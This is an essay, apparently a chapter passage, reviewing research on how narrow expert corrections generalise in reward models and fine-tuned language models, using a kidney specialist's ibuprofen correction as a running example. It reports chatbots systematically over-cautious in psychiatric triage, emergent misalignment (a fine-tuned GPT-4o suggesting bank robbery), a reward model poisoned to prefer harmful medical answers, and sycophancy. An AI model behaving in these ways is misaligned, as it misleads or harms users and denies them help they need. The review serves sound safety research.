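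C3PO limits how much a correction spreads to cases where it doesn't belong. A reward model can have the opposite problem, because what it learned from labels in one domain may not carry over when it scores answers in another. Wu and Choudhury (2025) tried to improve this transfer in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* with a method called DIAL, which needs labelled pairs from the source domain and unlabelled prompts and answers from the target domain.

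DIAL adds a second output, the critic, to the reward model. Training alternates between improving the critic's ability to tell the two domains apart and adjusting the shared layers so that it can't. Meanwhile the reward output learns from the source labels. The researchers measure the difference between domains by the Wasserstein distance W, roughly the least movement that would turn one set of representations into the other. They prove that

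error on target ≤ error on source + (K/2) W

where K limits how quickly the reward can change from one input to another. The bound helps only if answers that the model represents alike really do deserve similar scores.

The experiments tested DIAL in four settings with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The last column shows what a reward model achieved with labels from the target domain itself.

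| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Clean text to noisy internet posts (accuracy) | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset (accuracy) | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Fragments of student arguments to whole essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

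Three of the gains are modest. In the language test, DIAL already matched training on target labels, so there was little left to gain, and most of the transfer happened without DIAL. In the essay test, there was plenty of room to improve, but DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap, and a simpler method did slightly better on this measure. The essay test was also the only one that changed the task itself. The others changed the language, the polish or the number of labelled examples, while the reasons for preferring an answer stayed much the same.

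The ten-example result looks the most promising for a specialist with little time, but the reward model was also given 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same dataset, and the distinction was easy enough for ten labels alone to give 84.5% accuracy. Ten corrections about painkillers may not share one distinction that decides every other case.

Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that DIAL can align the wrong things. In an odd-one-out task, a model trained to pick a vegetable from among fruits could match fruits in one domain with vegetables in another and learn the wrong rule. In medicine, DIAL might match questions about ibuprofen with questions about hay fever tablets because people word them similarly. It would then spread the kidney question to answers that don't need it.

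### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

The effects of some training spread much further than its content suggests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the rate of such answers as about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

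In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in one field at a time, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same kinds of questions did not. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to consider robbing a bank.

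Training a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect. This setup is closer to RLHF because the model received only scores, not wrong answers to copy.

Reward models can change in the same way. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) started with a reward model that never preferred the harmful answer in their tests. They then trained it on 1,000 medical pairs with the harmful answer marked as better. After training, it preferred the harmful answer 86% of the time in seven other fields, including law and home safety, but only 17% of the time on the general questions that Betley and colleagues had used.

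The overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, fell by only 5.3 points, so a developer relying on that test could miss most of the damage. As a control, the researchers trained the same model to favour the politer of two sound medical answers. Even this harmless, narrow preference weakened the model's judgments in other fields. It scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of pairs, and the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones shrank from 37 points to 3.

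All these experiments used large and consistent amounts of bad data. When the OpenAI researchers mixed correct and incorrect health advice, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong (1,500 out of 6,000). A single mistaken label from the kidney specialist is far less bad data, and it is mixed in with other people's labels.

Other data may dilute the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on half harmful advice and half ordinary conversation. Only one, trained on risky financial advice, became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and others in which general tests no longer detected misalignment after dilution, but the models still showed it on prompts that resembled the training data.

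A summary score can hide differences too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and separately measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often behaved badly in different ways. The results of the five-prompt test would likewise mean little if the developer averaged them.

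### How few examples reversed the effect

The reversal experiments come closest to showing how widely good corrections spread. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers. After 120 examples of secure code, the misalignment rate was 0.1%. After the same number of correct health answers, which contained no code, it was 0.5%.

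Retraining on health advice corrected the model's general behaviour better than its original habit of writing insecure code. At the end of the longer training runs, that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

That may overstate what a specialist could achieve, because the examples returned the model to behaviour it had shown shortly before. Such rapid recovery may also not be robust. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with risky financial advice, then seemed to cure it with just 40 safe examples. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. As in the two-feature example, length was confounded with the intended lesson. Their result doesn't refute OpenAI's, which came from different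 data and a different model, but it is a good reason to repeat OpenAI's experiment with matched lengths.

### Training on one mathematics problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on a single problem per run. At each step the model wrote 1,024 answers, and a program rewarded those with the expected result. Training on a problem about wind pressure on a sail raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, by at least about 30 percentage points. Training on a different problem raised accuracy from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same result as training on 1,209 problems.

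The improvement extended to other branches of mathematics. Training on the sail problem also raised accuracy on the easier part of a school science test from 48.0% to 52.0%, while training on the larger set of problems lowered it to 42.2%. The model was nearly always right on the sail problem within 100 training steps, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand steps.

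The model can't have learned much mathematics from the sail problem, which it could almost solve already. The answer marked as correct was also slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7. For some problems, most of the benefit may have come from teaching the model to present its answers in the required format. Encouraging more varied output, without rewarding correct answers, also improved MATH500 accuracy by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 37.6-point gain from training on the problem that matched the full set.

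In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined when such results hold by measuring how often a model got at least one correct answer in several attempts. When a model often did, training on very little data or with poor rewards could produce broad gains. When it rarely did, training on one example generally helped only with the task the example came from. Even random rewards raised a Qwen model's MATH500 score from 40.8% to 57.5%, but they lowered a Llama model's from 32.5% to 26.8%.

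A capable model has probably already learned that ibuprofen can harm diseased kidneys and how to ask a user about his health, so one correction might lead it to use that knowledge more widely. If the specialist were correcting it about a risk discovered last month, the model would have no such knowledge to draw on, and the correction would more likely spread too little. However, her comparison would normally be one of thousands in training, whereas the sail problem was the only problem in its training run.

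### Why a narrow lesson becomes general

The leading explanation for these results is that training strengthens a trait or skill the model already has. The OpenAI researchers looked for such traits with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which responded to speech by morally questionable characters, became more active in every broadly misaligned model they examined. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its initial training text, and that fine-tuning on bad health advice strengthens a malicious one because this makes the advice more probable and so lowers the training loss. The model would then also give bad advice about money, because the same character influences its answers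 there.

A general feature can also account for most of the change in the reward model's scores. Suppose the specialist's two answers differ by 2 units in overall caution and by 1 unit on the kidney question. After one training step, caution accounts for four-fifths of the new gap between their scores, because its weight and the difference between the answers are both twice as large as for the kidney question. If two answers about hay fever tablets differ as much in caution, it will add the same amount to the gap between their scores.

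Other researchers explain emergent misalignment by the intent that the training data implies. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues found no broad effect when users in the data had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The code was still insecure, but writing it on request didn't imply malice. This fits the idea of a strengthened character quite well, and it suggests that the conversation around a correction affects what the model learns from it.

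*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to erosion of a model's earlier safety training. But the OpenAI researchers found similar misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so erosion can't be the whole explanation. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, because the evidence for each account comes from different data, models and training methods.

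The model's state before training seems to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity on questions before fine-tuning to predict which ones would get misaligned answers afterward. If this also works for preference labels, a developer could estimate where a specialist's correction will spread before training on it.

A model can learn the narrow lesson instead. Puri and Prakash describe work by Soligo and others in which a KL penalty confined bad behaviour to the training domain. But for the same total size of weight change, the general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was less affected by random changes to the weights. A developer who confines the kidney question to ibuprofen and related drugs may therefore have to run the five prompts again after each later round of training.

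## Whether the expert's judgment suits the people who receive the answer

Even if training works perfectly, and the model asks about kidney disease in exactly the cases the specialist had in mind, her rule could still be wrong for the people who use the model. In her clinic she advises one patient at a time, can see that patient's blood tests, and can change her advice at the next visit. The model usually has only the user's message, and it gives much the same answer to everyone who sends similar words.

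Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. It describes the model's answers as "more like *policies* than individual choices". In one of its examples, people ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so the model should probably answer. Other requests may be so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others.

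### A thousand people asking about ibuprofen

Suppose 1,000 people ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a backache, and 50 of them have kidney disease. If the model asks about their kidneys first, each of the 50 avoids an average harm h, and each of the other 950 suffers a small inconvenience c. Asking is worth it if

50h > 950c, which means h > 19c

More generally, if p is the share of people with kidney disease, the harm avoided has to exceed (1 − p)/p times the inconvenience. Doctors have long used similar reasoning. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* refers to therapeutic threshold models, which set out what a rational decision maker should do.

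A few days of ibuprofen won't seriously injure most people with kidney disease, and h is an average over all of them, so it is much smaller than the harm of one serious injury. If asking prevents one such injury for every 500 people with the disease, it is worthwhile only if that injury is worse than 9,500 needless questions (19 for each of the 500). It may well be, but that is less obvious than kidney damage being worse than 19 questions.

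The specialist's own patients are very different from the model's users. If 80% of her patients have kidney disease, asking is worthwhile when the harm avoided is more than a quarter of the inconvenience. If 1% of users have it, the harm must be more than 99 times the inconvenience. So even if she is right about the drug and right to ask everyone in her clinic, she could be wrong to want the model to ask every user. Her label doesn't show which group she was picturing, so this is another case of hidden context.

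The share of people with kidney disease is also hard to estimate from their messages. Some people who know they have it will mention it without being asked. The disease is therefore less common among people who don't mention their kidneys, and a larger proportion of those who do have it don't know.

### When a question beats a fixed rule

The model could also follow a fixed rule, such as always recommending ibuprofen or never recommending it. To compare these rules with asking, suppose a needless question does a person 1 unit of harm, going without ibuprofen does a healthy person 5, and taking it does a person with kidney disease 100 on average. The table gives the total harm for 1,000 people.

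| Policy | 4 have kidney disease | 50 have it | 800 have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommend ibuprofen | 400 | 5,000 | 80,000 |
| Never recommend it | 4,980 | 4,750 | 1,000 |
| Ask first, and everyone answers correctly | 996 | 950 | 200 |
| Ask first, but half of those affected don't know | 1,198 | 3,475 | 40,600 |

Asking people whether they have the disease is useful only if they can answer and the reply would change the advice. Asking is the best policy when 50 people are affected, even if half of them don't know it, but when only four are affected the benefit is too small to justify the question. In a group like the specialist's clinic, asking works well if patients know their own condition, but a blanket rule against ibuprofen is far safer if half of them don't.

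The model can also ask only some people. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 mention taking blood pressure tablets, and 40 of these have kidney disease, compared with 10 of the other 800. If the harm avoided is 30 times the inconvenience, asking everyone produces a net benefit of 550 units. Asking only the 200 produces 1,040, even though it misses ten people with the disease. The specialist's correction would be more useful if it taught the model which details in a message make the question worth asking.

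A quicker alternative is to put the condition in the answer, for example by recommending ibuprofen "unless you have kidney disease". Users don't have to reply, and the condition takes only a few seconds to read. But this protects people only if they notice the condition and realise that it applies to them.

### Where chatbots set the threshold

Chatbots already seem to lean towards caution, at least in psychiatry. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested how urgently chatbots rated the need for care in 112 invented cases. The options were routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment.

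The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In the other 763 of their 786 errors, they recommended care that was too urgent. They did this in about 80% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to be more over-cautious. They ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between categories. When the researchers moved those lines separately for each chatbot, accuracy improved and the chatbots recognised just as many emergencies. The adjusted lines worked on reworded messages about the same cases, but the researchers didn't test them on new cases.

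Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that the caution comes from training text full of stories about mental decline, or from post-training intended to reduce risk, but they didn't test either explanation. Expert corrections could plausibly contribute to the caution, since a specialist is more likely to notice an answer that misses a danger than one that sends someone to a doctor unnecessarily.

Some of the caution may be justified. If a missed emergency is many times worse than a needless appointment, a sensible policy will err far more often towards needless appointments. The correct category was also debatable in many cases, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

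### OpenAI's work with 170 clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the fullest public account of experts helping to change a widely used model. It describes an October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI drew more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the model's answers, and advised the company on its approach.

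OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and the answers it does and doesn't want. Outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies. The company then used the taxonomies in post-training and in measuring the results. The work covered self-harm and suicide, emotional reliance on the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania.

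OpenAI measured the change in three ways. Clinicians judged answers to difficult conversations, language models graded answers to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and the company estimated the change in real use.

| Area | Fall in undesired answers, judged by clinicians | Compliant answers in automated tests | Estimated fall in non-compliant answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
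| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | from 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | from 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | from 50% to 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous version of GPT-5, so the columns can't be compared directly. Still, going by the automated scores, non-compliant answers fell by 89% for psychosis and mania and by 94% for emotional reliance, far more than the clinicians found. OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to define a good answer, so some of that difference may come from the model learning the graders' criteria better than it learned what clinicians value.

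According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests around conversations that its existing models weren't yet handling well, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Such tests can also exaggerate progress, because they tend to leave out conversations that the old model handled well and the new one might handle badly. None of the tests in the addendum measures needless caution.

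OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, trained the model towards it and measured the result. The clinicians' judgments are the best evidence that the change was an improvement, because they at least come from outside the company's grading system. But the clinicians judged only written answers, and none of the three measurements shows whether users in distress were better off afterwards.

Like the three psychiatrists, the clinicians also disagreed with each other. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if they approved half of the answers, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved 80%.

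These results support the claim that a large group of experts, working with a developer, can help change a model's answers across a domain, but they don't show what any one clinician changed. OpenAI doesn't explain how it combined the clinicians' ideal answers, ratings and advice, or report training a model without some of them. It also made other changes, such as moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and its estimated 65% fall for self-harm includes the effect of additional safeguards.

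### Using the rest of the conversation

Psychosis and mania show why the model needs more than a general rule. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of either condition. To do more good than harm overall, a cautious answer given to everyone would have to prevent more than 1,400 times as much harm per affected person as it causes each other user.

Suppose the model instead detects warning signs in 90% of affected users and wrongly detects them in 1% of the rest. Of 10,000 users, it would flag about six affected people and 100 others. Most of the flags would be wrong, but the threshold among flagged users would fall from about 1,400 to 16.

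OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update meant to make better use of such signs. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognise when earlier parts of a conversation change the meaning of a later request. A separate model also writes short notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. Mental health experts helped decide when the model should write a note, how much earlier context might matter, and how long that context should remain relevant.

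In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe answers improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the absolute size of these gains is unclear. The tests again focused on difficult cases.

This time OpenAI also checked the effect on ordinary conversations and found no meaningful user preference between answers with and without the notes. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, and a mistake could affect several later conversations. The notes cover only acute risks of violence or self-harm, so the model would need some other kind of memory to take into account kidney disease that a user mentioned last week.

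### Good answers that people can't use

A clinician can approve an answer that doesn't help the person who reads it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study run from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical cases and asked what kind of care they would seek and which conditions might be relevant. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used their normal sources at home, mostly web searches or trusted health sites.

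Three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten cases, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Given the full text of a case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did better than the people using the models at naming a relevant condition and about as well at choosing the level of care.

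Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and users added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many users didn't include it in their final answer. On average, 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those users listed, so users were barely able to pick out the correct suggestions.

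The kidney specialist, by contrast, already knows the relevant medicine when she reads an answer. She can't tell from the text whether the man would reply to its question about his kidneys or give up on such a long answer before reaching it.

Testing with simulated users would not have revealed the problem. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results on individual cases didn't predict people's results. Scores on medical exam questions were also a poor predictor. A developer would therefore have to test the specialist's correction with people to find out whether it helps.

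The study has important limits. Its participants weren't ill, and the three models it tested between August and October 2024 are now old. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing details. Bean and colleagues expect them to do better on medical benchmarks but think it's unclear whether real users would benefit.

The design of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) responds to a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That study required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a clarifying question.

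Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five other models on 17 cases. Accuracy was 63.6% under exam-style conditions and 70.1% when the messages were written the way a patient might write them. In one asthma case, three models chose the emergency option in at most 24% of attempts when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words.

This suggests that the original figure depended heavily on the format, but the reply is weaker evidence about real users. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, each test used only one message, and language models wrote the patients' messages. The Oxford results are a reason to doubt that real patients would describe their symptoms as helpfully. The same doubt applies to the psychiatric cases, where a model wrote every relevant fact into each message.

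### Differences between countries and groups

The 1,000 people who send a message may also disagree about what makes a good answer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

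Part of the variation in preferences comes from people asking about different things. But the researchers also found groups of people who sent essentially the same message, such as a question about whether God exists, and still preferred different answers.

Researchers simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone in the UK or the US. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population poorly. In the American data, panels of 100 white participants chose better models for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size did, but worse models for people who weren't white. The most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of Americans when they compared it with three others.

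A panel of kidney specialists would also be small and unrepresentative, but a developer would choose it for its knowledge rather than its tastes. Kirk and colleagues also encouraged participants to discuss values and controversial subjects, where disagreement is likely. People probably disagree less about wanting accurate advice on ibuprofen, but they may well differ on how much warning they want and how much risk they will accept for pain relief.

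Similar differences appear when people write general principles instead of rating answers. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic gathered principles from members of the public and found that their concepts and values overlapped only about 50% with those in its own principles.

Users' circumstances vary as well as their preferences. In one conversation in the Oxford study, a model recommended both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, though all the participants lived in the UK. A less obvious mistake would be to assume that everyone can easily see a doctor. A specialist whose patients can get a free appointment tomorrow may prefer an answer that tells people to see a doctor. If a user would have to pay for the visit and lose a day's wages, the same answer may lead to no treatment at all.

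### Deferring to the expert

Users often can't judge whether medical advice is correct, which is the main reason to let experts decide what the model learns. Participants in the Oxford study could barely tell the models' right suggestions from the wrong ones. A man with kidney disease who takes ibuprofen on a model's advice may feel better and give the answer a thumbs-up. If his kidneys get worse months later, he may never connect the two. OpenAI's sycophancy update of April 2025 showed the danger of relying on what users like. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests when they lack information or think only of the short term.

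The case against deferring to experts is that they know the medicine but not the person. *When is it considered reasonable to start a risky and uncomfortable treatment* cites evidence that, for about a third of patients in intensive care, clinicians disagree with the patients, or those speaking for them, about whether treatment is appropriate. It also cites a finding that surgeons were more likely to recommend an operation to a patient than to choose it for themselves. Intensive care involves much harder choices than a backache, but the clinicians there had at least met the patients, while the kidney specialist has only read one message from the man.

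Patients often want something between deferring to the expert and making the choice themselves. *Are elderly people with co-morbidities involved adequately in medical decision making* reports a survey of 153 hospital patients. The largest group, about a third, wanted the doctor to make the final decision after considering their opinion, but the most common experience was not being asked for it. Among the 111 patients who had been asked for their opinion, 35% wanted a more active role than they had and 21% a more passive one. Neither approach would have suited most of the patients if it were always applied.

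One reply is that specialists should decide what is true and users should decide what matters to them. The specialist would determine that ibuprofen can harm diseased kidneys, and the user would decide whether pain relief is worth the risk. This is sensible but incomplete, because an answer can't include every fact. Somebody has to decide which risks are serious enough to mention, and that decision combines medical knowledge with a view about how much caution people want.

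Supporters of deference can also point out that doctors' values already influence care. *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* argues that decisions about intensive care can depend on which physician happens to be on duty, and that patients are often unaware of this. A trained model would treat people more consistently. But if it learned from one specialist, her values would influence the answers every user received, and a user who asked the same model for a second opinion would probably get her opinion again.

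The paper suggests that when doctors know their colleagues would offer a different treatment, they should offer it too or at least tell the patient that views differ. A model could do the same, but only if the developer had asked more than one specialist. Doing so would make sense mainly when specialists disagree about values or the evidence is unsettled. If nearly all kidney specialists agree that a drug is dangerous for a patient, presenting two views to choose between would mislead him.

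Deference can also go wrong when an expert's advice becomes a habit that protects the adviser. Anthropic warns that a model trained always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest, could learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is helping. It presents this as its current understanding and doesn't cite an experiment on that rule, but the claim fits the evidence that narrow training can change a model's behaviour more broadly.

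A developer could ask experts and users separate questions instead of asking either group which answer is better. Specialists could estimate how often, and how badly, a few days of ibuprofen harms someone with kidney disease. Users could say how much they mind being asked about their kidneys. Weighing the harm against the annoyance for 1,000 people requires both answers and the share of users who have the disease, and the specialist's preference label contains none of this information.
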